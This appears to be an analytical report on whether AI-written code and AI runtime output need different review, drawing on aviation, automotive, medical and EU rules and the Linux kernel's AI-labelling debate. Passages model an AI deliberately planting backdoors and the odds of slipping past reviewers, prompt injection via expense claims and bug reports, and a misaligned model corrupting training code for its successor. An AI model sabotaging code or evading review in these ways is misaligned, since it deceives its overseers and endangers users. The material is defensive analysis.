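A model that repeatedly tries to plant flaws risks exposure because it has to submit each one for review, whereas an outsider can search finished code in private. This is the usual reply, and developers also make it in their safety arguments, but it is much weaker when people lack time to read most of the code. Suppose the model chooses flaws the AI reviewer never notices, so that only people can catch them. In the example with 1,000 changes, each attempt has a 50% chance of discovery, and ten independent attempts have a 99.9% chance of at least one discovery. With 8,000 changes, the chance per attempt falls to one in 16, and the chance of at least one discovery in ten attempts falls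 to 48%.

Reviewers can also catch a flaw without recognising it as sabotage. The maintainer who refused the malicious change in July 2026 was dealing with fake accounts as well as suspicious code, but a reviewer who finds only a missing condition in a query will probably assume it is a mistake, ask for a correction and move on. Someone might have to connect several such mistakes across different changes to recognise sabotage.

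To stay hidden, a planted flaw has to get past later reviewers as well as the first one. In Yang's test, GPT-6 Sol found 58 flaws that GPT-5.6 Sol had missed, while the older model found only four that GPT-6 Sol missed. A company that rechecks its old code with each new model may therefore find a backdoor months after it was merged, though someone may already have used it by then.

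## How do rules for safety-critical software treat the two?

Safety engineers distinguished between a product and the tools used to make it long before language models existed. They treat a model that writes code as a tool, and they must verify its output unless they have shown that the tool can be trusted. They treat a model that runs in the finished product as part of that product. None of the main rules covers code merely because an AI wrote it.

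### One pump and two models

An infusion pump pushes a drug into a patient's vein at a set rate. Suppose a manufacturer asks a coding model to write the pump's alarm code, which warns a nurse if the line is blocked. The finished code compares a pressure reading with a fixed limit and calls no model. If the code wrongly ignores the sensor for a minute after each restart, every pump has that flaw. An engineer can find the flaw before the pump goes on sale by restarting a pump with a blocked line.

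Suppose the pump also contains a model that suggests doses at the bedside, based on the patient's weight and recent test results. It may give sensible suggestions for thousands of patients and a dangerous one for somebody unlike the people in its training data. Engineers can test the model before sale, but they can't inspect the doses it will suggest later. The dose feature therefore carries runtime risk, unlike the alarm code, which carries development-time risk.

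### Tool qualification

A compiler, which turns source code into processor instructions, can introduce an error into a program whose source code is correct, so safety standards have rules for tools. In a process called tool qualification, a company shows that it can rely on a tool for a particular job. The aviation standard DO-178C requires a qualified tool to give at least as much confidence as the work it replaces, according to *DO-330 Test tool qualification for aerospace applications*, a briefing from LDRA, which sells testing tools.

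The FAA's *AC 20-115D* (2017), a circular from the US aviation regulator, tells companies to meet the objectives of DO-178C and, where applicable, those of DO-330, its companion document on tools. DO-178C grades aircraft software from Level A, where a failure could be catastrophic, to Level D, where it would have a minor effect, and Level E, where it would have no effect on safety. According to a table from Rapita Systems, another tool vendor, a tool that could insert an error into the software needs TQL-1, the strictest qualification, for Level A software and TQL-4 for Level D. A tool that could only fail to detect an error needs TQL-4 or TQL-5.

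*FTP 1055*, an explanatory paper on DO-178C that is not official guidance, states that a company does not need to qualify a tool that could introduce errors if the company verifies the tool's output, including source code, independently of the tool.

The standards for cars and industrial systems follow similar reasoning. ISO 26262, part 8, combines two ratings into a tool confidence level (TCL). The first, tool impact, is TI2 if the tool could introduce an error into a safety-related part of the car or fail to detect one, and TI1 if it could do neither. The second, tool error detection, runs from TD1, where the company has high confidence that it would prevent or detect the tool's errors, to TD3, where it has little. IEC 61508, part 3, puts tools in three classes. T1 tools, such as text editors, contribute nothing to the running program themselves. T2 tools can miss a defect but not create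 one, and T3 tools produce output that contributes to the running program.

| Standard | How it would class a model that writes code | How checks or other evidence affect the demands |
|---|---|---|
| DO-178C with DO-330 (aircraft) | Could insert an error: TQL-1 to TQL-4 | No qualification if the company verifies the output independently |
| ISO 26262, part 8 (cars) | Could introduce an error: TI2 | TD1 gives TCL1, which requires no qualification; TD3 gives TCL3, the most demanding level |
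| IEC 61508, part 3 (industrial systems) | Contributes to the running program: T3, like a compiler | Without evidence that the tool meets its specification, the company must control the effects of its faults in other ways |

None of these three standards governs infusion pumps, but their reasoning is easy to apply to the alarm code. The coding model could introduce an error, but engineers who check the code against its requirements and test it on a real pump are relying on those checks rather than on the model. If they installed the code without checking it, they would be relying on the model and would have to show that it is reliable enough.

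An AI reviewer would need a less strict level of qualification than a model that writes code, because it can miss an error but cannot introduce one. But an AI reviewer is harder to use without qualification. Engineers can verify the code a model writes, but when an AI reviewer finds nothing wrong, they can verify that result only by repeating the review, which removes the reason for using it.

The demands also apply to tools that build other tools. Suppose a company uses a model to write a program that will generate aircraft code, and nobody verifies the model's work. A passage of DO-330 quoted by FAS, a forum on aviation software, would require the model to meet the same qualification level as the program it wrote.

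### Can a company qualify a language model?

The most obvious obstacle is that a model may answer the same request differently each time. DO-178B, the edition before DO-178C, allowed companies to qualify only deterministic tools, which always give the same output for the same input in the same environment. EASA's *AMC 20-115D Airborne Software Development Assurance Using EUROCAE ED-12 and RTCA DO-178*, the European counterpart of the FAA circular, still lets some companies use their established DO-178B processes for new software.

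However, variation is probably not the main difficulty. A company could run a fixed copy of a model with its random choices switched off, and the model could still make the same mistake every time. Tan (2026) argues in *Dependable AI-Assisted Engineering* that whether a generator is deterministic doesn't settle whether its output is acceptable. That depends on the requirement, how engineers check the output, and what they do when the evidence is insufficient.

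A harder problem is that nobody can fully specify what a general coding model should do. *ESBMC* (2026), a survey of a program that checks software mathematically, lists what DO-330 would require if engineers relied on that program: a document describing its intended behaviour and limits, a plan for verifying it, a process for handling faults, and controls to ensure that developers use the qualified version. This is difficult even for a tool with a narrow purpose. A coding model would have to meet the requirement that it write correct code for any request in English, which is far too broad to verify.

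A company would also have to repeat the qualification when the tool changed. *ESBMC* warns that each release that changes what the tool can do may need to be qualified again. *Foundation Models for Software Engineering of Cyber-Physical Systems* (2025) raises the same problem for language models, because qualification is slow and expensive. A supplier may replace a model several times before a company finishes qualifying the first version. The company could keep using the old version if the supplier allowed it, but it would miss the improvements.

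Qualification might be feasible for a narrow, repetitive task. Tan describes accepting a model's output on statistical grounds, which requires a fixed model, a steady supply of similar tasks and trustworthy answers to check the output against. If a model completed 3,000 such tasks without a dangerous error, the company could be 95% confident that the true rate of dangerous errors was below about one in 1,000. That result wouldn't apply to a new model or a different kind of task, and one in 1,000 may still be too high for an alarm.

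For now, verifying an AI tool's output is more practical than qualifying the tool, and the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) accepts this approach in principle. In a paper for a September conference of aviation authorities, EASA (2026) wrote that AI tools may not need qualification if their outputs are "fully and independently verified". It added that a company that relies on unverified output for safety should qualify the tool, with stricter qualification where the risk is greater.

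A company might ask a second model to check the first one's code, but that check may not be independent. Tan cites research on more than 350 language models that found substantially correlated errors, even among models from different companies. Yang and colleagues' test of AI reviewers also found shared blind spots.

Verification for aircraft software is also much more thorough than an ordinary code review. DO-178C requires engineers to trace source code to the requirements it implements, which makes a hidden extra function easier to notice because no requirement calls for it. Tracing is less helpful for finding a missing check, because if nobody wrote down that the pump's alarm must work immediately after a restart, the faulty code could match every written requirement. Tan makes the same point more generally, noting that a checker can be sound while the rule it checks leaves out part of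 what people need.

Tan tried this approach on the structural analysis of part of an aircraft wing. A model wrote a program that generated the part's geometry, and the program passed all 23 automatic checks at the first attempt. Later in the analysis, some calculated stresses looked acceptable, but the evidence for the calculation's accuracy didn't meet a standard set in advance, so Tan's procedure sent those results to an engineer instead of passing them. The trial shows how a company can refuse a favourable result that lacks enough evidence, though a single trial by the method's own author can't establish that the method makes engineering safer.

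Standards bodies are working on more specific rules. ELISA (2026), a project on using Linux in safety-critical systems, lists a draft standard, ISO 22440, that has an appendix on classifying and qualifying AI tools. EASA also treats AI-based tools as a separate strand of work, according to Waller's presentation *EASA Artificial Intelligence (AI) Roadmap*.

Another weakness of the existing rules is that they were written for tools that make mistakes, such as compilers, not for a model that might plant a backdoor on purpose.

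### Rules for a model in operation

Nobody can verify every dose suggestion before the pump makes it, so the rules for the dose feature focus on the model's data, its limits, the people who supervise it and how the manufacturer monitors it after sale.

In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates infusion pumps. According to the law firm Morrison Foerster (2025), the FDA's draft guidance of January 2025 applies to devices with at least one AI-enabled software function. The guidance recommends what manufacturers should include in their applications and how they should design, deploy and maintain such devices. It would cover the dose feature but not the alarm code, which uses no model when it runs. The FDA later listed the guidance among the documents it still planned to finalise.

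The FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025) contains its finalised advice on changing such a model after approval. Knobbe Martens, another law firm, describes the plan as a document that sets out which changes the manufacturer will make and how it will assess them. For example, the maker of the pump could plan to retrain the dose model each year on new patient records and specify the tests each new version must pass. FDA guidance is not legally binding, but it shows manufacturers what the agency expects to see.

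European aviation rules for AI are less advanced. EASA published its first proposal in November 2025. Comments closed in March 2026, and EASA had not responded to them by September, according to AVweb's *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit*. A further proposal is meant to apply the general framework to particular areas of aviation. The first proposal covers systems that assist people or work with them. It deals with supervised and unsupervised machine learning and leaves generative AI for later, according to Unmanned Airspace's *EASA opens consultation on AI in aviation*. A language model that advised pilots would therefore fall largely outside its detailed provisions.

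In June, EASA (2026) also released a draft concept paper on more autonomous systems, including operations with the human user elsewhere or absent. The paper is guidance, not law. ED-324/ARP6983, an industry standard for developing machine-learning parts of aircraft, was still a draft when Tan wrote in October, but its publishers planned to release it by the end of the year.

The EU's AI Act is law, but the requirements that matter most for the pump do not apply yet. In July 2026, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* postponed several of the Act's deadlines and changed its definition of a safety component. An AI system in a medical device is high-risk if the system is a safety component and the device needs a third-party conformity assessment. The high-risk requirements, which include risk management, record-keeping and human oversight, will apply to such products from 2 August 2028. A pump model already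 on the market by then will be exempt unless its design changes significantly.

A manufacturer would find it hard to exclude the dose feature from the safety components by arguing that it merely assists the nurse. The amended Act does exclude systems intended only for user assistance from its description of a safety function, but Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) notes that a system still qualifies if its failure would endanger health or safety. A wrong dose suggestion could lead the nurse to give an overdose.

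Most of the Act's high-risk requirements don't apply directly to aircraft, but aviation rules must take them into account. The July amendments extended this arrangement to machinery, and the European Commission must add corresponding requirements to the machinery rules by 2 August 2028. Medical devices remain under the Act, although the Commission can limit the Act's requirements where medical device law already covers them equally well.

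### Does it matter that an AI wrote the code?

Suppose the manufacturer removes the dose feature and sells a pump with only the AI-written alarm code. Whether the AI Act covers that code depends on the Act's definition of an AI system: a machine-based system, designed to operate with some autonomy, that "infers, from the input it receives, how to generate outputs". Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a marked-up copy of the law, shows that the July changes did not alter this definition. The alarm code compares a number with a limit, so it doesn't meet the definition.

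The alarm code is an AI system only if it meets the Act's definition, which describes how a system works, not who wrote it. According to the Act's introductory text, the definition should not cover systems based on rules that natural persons alone have defined. The alarm code may not qualify for that exclusion because a model wrote it, but this doesn't by itself make the code an AI system.

A harder case is a model that analyses thousands of patient records to identify when patients deteriorate, then writes the result as a long series of fixed conditions. The code would look ordinary, but its rules would have come from data, as in some simple machine-learning systems. The Commission has published guidelines on the definition, but Citeline's *EU Clarifies AI System Definition, Including Specific Medical Technologies* reports that they leave grey areas for medical technology.

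The Act does apply to the coding model. A manufacturer that uses one is a "deployer" of an AI system and must take measures to support its staff's understanding of AI. The Act also requires suppliers of systems that generate synthetic text to mark their output as artificial, and systems already on sale before August 2026 had until 2 December to comply. This marking requirement is the closest the Act comes to a rule about authorship, but it does not mention source code, and it applies to the model's supplier rather than the pump's maker.

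So the rules for AI in products don't apply to the alarm code, but the rules for medical devices do. EU law requires manufacturers to develop device software according to the state of the art, including verification and validation, whoever wrote the code. This division seems sensible, because an alarm that misses a blocked line is equally dangerous whether a person or a model made the mistake, and the manufacturer can test for the mistake in the same way.

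### Rules that apply to all code

The EU's Cyber Resilience Act covers most products with digital elements, such as programs and connected devices. It requires manufacturers to sell them without known exploitable vulnerabilities and to handle new ones during a support period. Under the version adopted in 2024, manufacturers must start reporting vulnerabilities that attackers are exploiting on 11 September 2026, and most other duties start on 11 December 2027.

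If a company sold the expense tool in Europe as a program that customers installed, this Act would cover both versions. It defines a vulnerability as a weakness in the product that a cyber threat can exploit. This includes the missing condition in version A, and the definition seems broad enough to include the way version B runs whatever query the model returns. The manufacturer would be responsible in both cases, and could not excuse the flaw on the grounds that a model had written the code or the query.

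The European Union's Cyber Resilience Act does not cover the infusion pump, because it excludes medical devices, along with most cars and certified aircraft equipment, which have their own rules. If a high-risk AI system comes under both this act and the AI Act, and it meets the Cyber Resilience Act's security requirements, it is presumed to meet the AI Act's cybersecurity requirements to the extent that the two overlap. It must still meet the AI Act's other requirements, such as human oversight.

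In the United States, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) publishes the Secure Software Development Framework, a voluntary set of recommended practices for companies. They include reviewing source code, testing the finished program and fixing vulnerabilities found later. In 2024, NIST added a profile for generative AI, which extends the framework to developing models and integrating them into other software. For example, it covers protecting training data from tampering.

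The profile explicitly makes no distinction between source code written by people and by AI, because it assumes that developers should evaluate all source code for vulnerabilities before using it. This approach depends on developers doing that evaluation, and staff may not have time to read most of what their models write.

NIST's profile is less useful for runtime risk because it covers building a model into a program but not deploying or operating the finished system. A developer could use it to review the design of version B before release, but would need other guidance on how to supervise the tool's queries afterwards.

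### Software that an agent changes in service

Most of these rules assume that people finish a product, check it and then release it. An agent could make those stages less distinct. For example, the pump's manufacturer might let an agent watch for faults in pumps used in hospitals, write corrections to the alarm code and install them overnight.

The agent meets the AI Act's definition of an AI system, because it infers what code to write. It is less clear whether the agent is a safety component of the pump. The Act defines a safety component as part of a product, and this agent might run on the manufacturer's own computers, where it looks more like a development tool. The Act's rule on "substantial modification" doesn't cover the corrected alarm code, because the rule concerns changes to AI systems and the code is still not an AI system.

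The FDA's change plans don't fit well either. The August 2025 guidance is for AI-enabled functions, and it says the manufacturer should describe changes in advance, which isn't possible when an agent repairs unexpected faults. Ordinary rules on modifying medical devices would still apply, but they rely on the manufacturer to assess a change before releasing it, and the overnight agent would skip that step.

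The EU has begun to prepare for products that contain agents. The July amendments list the kinds of AI that independent assessment bodies can apply to assess, and put "Agentic AI" in a category for emerging technologies that the other categories don't cover. This identifies who may assess an agent, but doesn't specify how they should assess code that the agent hasn't written yet.

The manufacturer could avoid much of the uncertainty by having engineers verify each correction before installation. The agent would then be a tool whose output people check, and the existing rules would apply without much difficulty. Verification takes time, however, and the delay can also be dangerous if patients are relying on a faulty alarm. The manufacturer could reduce that danger by letting the agent warn hospitals immediately while the correction waits for approval.

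## Should the two be reviewed differently?

Yes, mainly because people can read AI-written code before it runs, while a program usually acts on a model's runtime output before anyone has time to read it. Whether a person or a model wrote the code is a weaker reason for different treatment.

Project policies and security guidance contain four positions on whether to review the two differently. The first is to judge code by what it does, whoever wrote it. The second is to give AI-written code extra scrutiny, label it or ban it. The third concerns runtime output, where security bodies advise developers to treat whatever a model produces as untrusted input and to contain it. The fourth, which is newer, is to govern an agent as one actor with an identity and permissions, because the distinction between writing code and acting is becoming less clear. Only the first two contradict each other, so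 a company could adopt either of them along with the third and fourth.

### Judging code by what it does

Linus Torvalds, who created the Linux kernel (the core of the operating system), is the best-known defender of this view. In October 2026, kernel developers debated whether contributors should still have to label patches (proposed changes) they wrote with AI help. Linuxiac's *Linus Torvalds Rejects AI Coding Bans as Linux Rethinks Disclosure Rules* (2026) reports Torvalds's argument that developers need to understand their code and that the choice of tool doesn't matter. He suggested sarcastically that developers should also give up compilers to prove they understand their programs.

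The comparison with compilers is only partly apt, because a compiler translates a precisely defined language, whereas a model has to fill in whatever an English request leaves out. But Torvalds isn't proposing that anyone skip reading the code. The Linux kernel documentation's *AI Coding Assistants* requires a human to review all AI-generated code, sign it off and take full responsibility for it. An AI agent must not sign off a patch, because only a human can legally certify where the code came from.

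Torvalds's test isn't purely about the code either, since it depends on whether the contributor understands it. The maintainers who accept or reject patches can't observe that understanding directly. The Linux kernel documentation's *Kernel Guidelines for Tool-Generated Content* lets them ask for a fuller explanation, but a contributor could get that from a model too.

According to Slashdot's *Linux Maintainers Can Now Submit AI-Generated Code Without Declaring It* (2026), Claude Code wrote the implementation, tests and first documentation for one of Torvalds's own patches under his direction. Torvalds, a leading expert, missed a race condition (a flaw in which the result depends on the accidental timing of two operations), but ordinary review caught it. Most contributors can't count on the same scrutiny, because a patch from Torvalds attracts more skilled readers than a stranger's does.

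The Linux kernel project also uses AI to review patches. Posch (2026), in *Linux Kernel Drops AI Tag Requirement, Uses Meta AI For Code Reviews*, reports that developers run several leading models on each patch, partly to filter out false problems reported by a single model. Because this check covers every patch, it doesn't depend on knowing who wrote the code, so an AI label is useful mainly for deciding which patches get the most human attention.

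### Extra scrutiny, labels and bans

*Project:Council/AI policy* records that in April 2024 the council of Gentoo, a project that packages the Linux kernel with other software, voted to forbid contributions created with the help of AI language tools. The council can reconsider if someone makes the case for a tool that raises no copyright, ethical or quality concerns. On quality, heise's *Gentoo Linux bans AI code* reports that the developer Michał Górny thinks language models can help people who know what they are doing, but doesn't trust every contributor to use them well.

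Of Gentoo's three concerns, only quality is about flaws in the code. Better review wouldn't settle the other two, since a well-tested function could still infringe somebody's copyright. The ban also doesn't cover software that other projects write with AI and Gentoo only packages, including the kernel, so it protects Gentoo's own contributions but covers only part of the code its users run.

Posch writes that most open-source projects have banned or heavily restricted AI contributions, but gives no count. From early 2026, the kernel project's documentation instead asked contributors to add an "Assisted-by" line naming the AI tool and model.

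Supporters of the label wanted it to help with reviewing patches and tracing code. Greg Kroah-Hartman, a senior maintainer, argued in a July 2026 thread on removing the label that it was already useful for many patches, because he knew from it to review them as AI-assisted work. Another maintainer wrote in the same thread that such information helped in deciding how to review a patch and how urgently. Jonathan Corbet (2026), who maintains the kernel's documentation, recalled that if a model turned out to be prone to a certain security flaw, the project could use the labels to find code written with that model's help. He couldn't say whether this would ever be useful.

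### Does authorship predict risk?

For roughly the same kind of code, whether a person or a model wrote it seems to predict little about its risk on average. In a matched comparison, Mao and colleagues found almost the same rate of high-risk alerts in AI-written and human code. The task matters far more, since the models in Veracode's tests usually avoided weak cryptography but seldom avoided log injection. A reviewer would therefore learn more about a patch's risk from knowing that it writes users' text to a log than from knowing that a model wrote it.

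However, that comparison covered only code that people had chosen to keep. Maintainers also have to deal with patches that are never merged, and AI may have made the average incoming patch worse even if the average merged patch is as good as before. According to the kernel's guidance for AI assistants, maintainers waste too much time on unverified bug reports and untested fixes.

Averages can also hide a shared flaw. A thousand programmers with bad habits will make different mistakes, but one model can repeat the same mistake across a thousand projects. A trigger trained into the model could have the same effect.

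A project can add scrutiny without giving the maintainer more to read. The Linux kernel documentation instructs an AI assistant that finds a non-trivial bug to try to write a reproducer, a small program that triggers the bug. The assistant must then write a fix, test it and state anything it couldn't check. This puts more of the work on the sender, who can use AI to do it. The same evidence would be just as useful for a bug that a person found, so a project could ask everyone for it.

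### Can a label work if authors can leave it out?

The Linux kernel's label for AI-assisted changes seems to have missed many of them. Linux Stans' *Linux Kernel Quits Making Devs Admit AI Use. Linus Explains* (2026) reports that 1,884 of 18,533 changes (10.2%) in one development cycle carried the label. One maintainer, Dave Airlie, guessed that about 90% of contributors used language models. Contributors may use them for only some patches, so his guess doesn't give the share of changes that AI helped with.

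If q is the share of changes that had AI help and l is the share with a label, and all the labels are truthful, the chance that an unlabelled change had AI help is:

(q − l) / (1 − l)

With l at 10.2%, this chance is about 55% if AI helped with 60% of the changes, and about 89% if it helped with 90%. In both cases, a reviewer who relaxed on seeing no label would be wrong more often than not. Tracing would also suffer, because a search for labels would find only about 17% of the AI-assisted changes if AI helped with 60% of all changes.

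Some contributors had never read the rule, and others kept quiet for fear of a backlash. Giving labelled patches lower priority makes this worse, because honest contributors then wait longer than those who leave the label out. Torvalds had argued in January that people who send poor AI-written patches don't label them anyway. Stoakes (2026) quotes another developer, Vlastimil Babka, who said that nobody could enforce the rule because contributors can deny having used AI.

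Laurent Pinchart, a kernel developer, replied to such objections that a project still needs clear expectations, even if some people ignore them. This is reasonable. The kernel requires contributors to state where their code came from, and although a maintainer can't verify every statement, the requirement gives the project grounds to act against somebody who lied. But a rule like this can only support trust between people who already mean to be honest, and it doesn't protect against a saboteur.

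In July, Christian Brauner proposed shortening the label to "Assisted-by: LLM", arguing that naming models gave their makers free advertising and gave reviewers little information. The shorter label would have stopped people from tracing patches to particular models. Corbet also noted that at least one maintainer was deleting the labels before accepting patches. Konstantin Ryabitsev suggested listing what the model had done, such as design, code or tests. That would help a reviewer more than the model's name, because tests are weaker evidence when the same model also wrote the code.

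About 30 leading developers agreed to drop the label at a meeting on 8 October, and Kroah-Hartman came to support its removal. By early November, the guidance for AI assistants no longer contained the requirement. But the kernel's rules still do not fully reflect Torvalds's view. Under the separate guidelines on generated content, which the proposal left unchanged, contributors are asked to explain which tools they used and for which parts, and each maintainer may treat such a patch like any other, examine it more closely or reject it outright.

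A company has less reason than a public project to give up on labels, because it can configure its coding tools to add them automatically. A developer could still paste in unlabeled code from another tool.

### Treating runtime output as untrusted

A review of version B should decide what the program lets the model's queries do. Labelling the queries as AI-written would be pointless, since everyone knows that a model writes them. The UK National Cyber Security Centre's *Prompt injection is not SQL injection* compares a language model to a "confused deputy", a program with high privileges that someone with lower privileges tricks into acting for them. In version B, the deputy is the expense tool, and the less privileged party is the contractor who hides an instruction in an expense claim.

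Developers can repair an ordinary confused deputy by making it check on whose behalf each request is made. A language model has no reliable way to make that check, so the NCSC calls it "inherently confusable". The Record, a cybersecurity news site, reports the NCSC's warning that there may never be a proper fix for prompt injection. The NCSC therefore advises reducing both the likelihood and the impact of an attack. If a system can't tolerate the remaining security risk, a language model may be the wrong tool for it. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK NCSC Raises Alarms Over Prompt Injection Attacks* notes that the NCSC's recommendations follow ETSI TS 104 223, a European technical standard on the security of AI systems.

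A strict version of containment would give each request only the permissions shared by everyone whose text is in the prompt. The contractor has no right to read the database, so version B couldn't run any query while the contractor's claim was in its prompt. The developers would have to show the model invented claims instead of real ones, which would be a small inconvenience. An agent whose job is to read strangers' emails and act on them would lose most of its usefulness under the same rule. The Record mentions a proposed defence whose author admitted that it would "massively limit the capabilities of AI agents".

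Containment can also help against a flaw in trusted code if the limit is enforced outside that code. For example, if the database itself blocks employees from seeing other teams' records, Version A's missing condition exposes none of those records, because the database applies the rule to every query, whether it comes from the codebase or a model has just written it.

It fails if the boundary itself is flawed. If a model wrote the database rule and the rule lets everyone through, version B has no protection, however carefully the company monitors its queries. It also can't do much about code that needs dangerous permissions to do its job. The part of the tool that reimburses employees has to be able to send money, and a flaw there could send it to the wrong account. Code that limits what a model can do later therefore most needs careful reading before release.

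### Governing the agent as one actor

OWASP moved towards this approach in August 2026 with its companion list on models as actors. The NCSC's comparison with a deputy also lends it some support, since a deputy acts with authority delegated by somebody else. The kernel's guidance for AI assistants applies the idea on a small scale by allowing an assistant to find a bug and prepare a fix but not to send anything itself. This limit applies however good the assistant's code is, but it is only a written instruction, so it works only if the assistant follows it or the developer also withholds the means to send messages.

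The best argument for reviewing the two together is that separate reviews can each miss part of what happened. When an agent removes an access check because of a misleading bug report, the code reviewer may never see the report, and a security team that monitors commands sees nothing unusual. If the agent has its own identity, and one record connects everything it read, ran and wrote, either could find the cause. The company could also stop the agent everywhere at once by withdrawing its credentials.

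An identity is useful only where other systems check it. PocketOS's hosting company accepted a stray access token without checking who was using it. In AISI's incident, agents acted through fake accounts on a public website. AISI could trace these actions through its own records, but the project's maintainer could not.

A review process that focuses on the agent can also overlook the code the agent leaves behind. Suppose an agent may edit files and open pull requests but may not touch the expense database. It writes version A on Monday, a colleague merges the code on Tuesday, and the company shuts the agent down on Friday. The query then runs for years through the tool's own database account, which can read every team's records. The code has more access than the agent had, and it keeps that access after the company withdraws the agent's credentials.

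So the company still has to review an agent's code for what it will be able to do once merged, not for what the agent was allowed to do. It should also link each merged change to the session that produced it. If the agent later turns out to have followed a planted instruction, the company can find everything else the agent wrote that day.

### Review of the four combinations

Applied to the expense tool, the positions suggest a different review for each combination of authorship and runtime use:

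| | People wrote it, no model at run time | A model wrote it, no model at run time (version A) | People wrote it, model at run time (version B) | A model wrote it, model at run time (version B) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **What to inspect** | The stored query and who can see its result | The same, plus anything the model read that could have misled it | The program around the model, the database account and a sample of queries | All of these, starting with the database account |
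| **When** | Before the merge | Before the merge | Before release, then for as long as the tool is in use | Before the merge and throughout use |
| **By whom** | A colleague and automatic tools | A colleague who can explain the query without the model's help, and automatic tools | A colleague for the code, the database's administrator for permissions, and staff who monitor the logs | The same people, with the administrator setting the permissions personally |
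| **What evidence suffices** | A test in which the tool refuses a request for another team's total | The same test, written by someone other than the model | Proof that the database refuses forbidden queries, and a measured error rate for the totals | The same, using forbidden queries that a person chose |
| **After a failure** | Correct the query and search for similar ones | Also check other code from the same model or session | Suspend the tool, restore any lost records, narrow the permissions and check the logs for similar cases | Do all of this, and look for a fault in the code as well as in the output |

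The first two columns differ only slightly. Torvalds's position implies that the same test has to pass whoever wrote the query. A reviewer can usually rely on a colleague who wrote the query by hand to explain it, but someone who accepted it from a model may not be able to. After a failure, developers can use the knowledge of which model wrote the query to decide where to look next, which was Corbet's second reason for labels.

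Adding a model at run time changes review much more, because review has to continue after release and needs a different kind of evidence. A model's refusal of one request shows little about whether it will refuse the next, so the evidence of what it can access has to come from the database's permissions. Permissions can't guarantee that the totals are accurate, so the company has to measure how often they are wrong and decide whether that error rate is acceptable.

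### How much review is enough?

Few companies could take this much care over every piece of code. The kernel's guidelines on generated content exempt small uses of tools, such as correcting spelling and renaming variables. For other uses, under the guidelines, contributors should expect scrutiny in proportion to how much of a patch a tool generated. That amount is easy to judge but is only a rough guide to the danger, because a missing access check may involve only one line.

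The possible damage is a better guide. Suppose that 5% of changes contain a flaw, that a review catches half of the flaws, and that it costs £100 of a colleague's time. The review is worthwhile if:

0.05 × 0.5 × damage > £100

A £100 review is worthwhile when a flaw would cost more than £4,000. If AI-written changes were twice as likely to contain a flaw, the threshold for them would fall to £2,000. With these invented figures, authorship changes the decision only when the damage would be between £2,000 and £4,000. A script that would cost £200 to redo isn't worth reviewing whether a person or an AI wrote it, and a payment system that could lose £1 million is worth far more than one review in either case.

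A throwaway script that fills a test database with invented receipts hardly needs review. It does need limits on what it can reach, because it would do far more damage if it connected to the live database by mistake. The company can skip the review if it runs the script in a sandbox with no real data or credentials.

A payment system justifies both careful code review and firm limits. If a model proposes refunds, the program around it could refuse any above £50, but an attacker could then request many small ones. Ten thousand refunds of £50 in a day would total £500,000. A daily limit on the total would cap the loss, and a person could approve anything beyond it. Because these limits are ordinary code, the company can read and test them thoroughly before release.

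An AI laboratory's training code prepares the data for a new model and scores the model's answers as it learns. A flaw in this code may cause no visible harm when the code runs, because the resulting model can look like one that performs poorly for ordinary reasons. Fixing the code later doesn't fix a model already trained with it, so the laboratory may have to repeat expensive training.

Authorship matters more here than in the other two cases. A misaligned model that writes training code could pass its goals on to its successor, and would be a poor choice as the code's only reviewer. A laboratory has good reason to record which model wrote each change, and to have a person and a different model check any code that selects training data or determines which answers to reward. A script that only charts the results needs no extra care unless staff will rely on the chart to decide whether the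 new model is safe to release.
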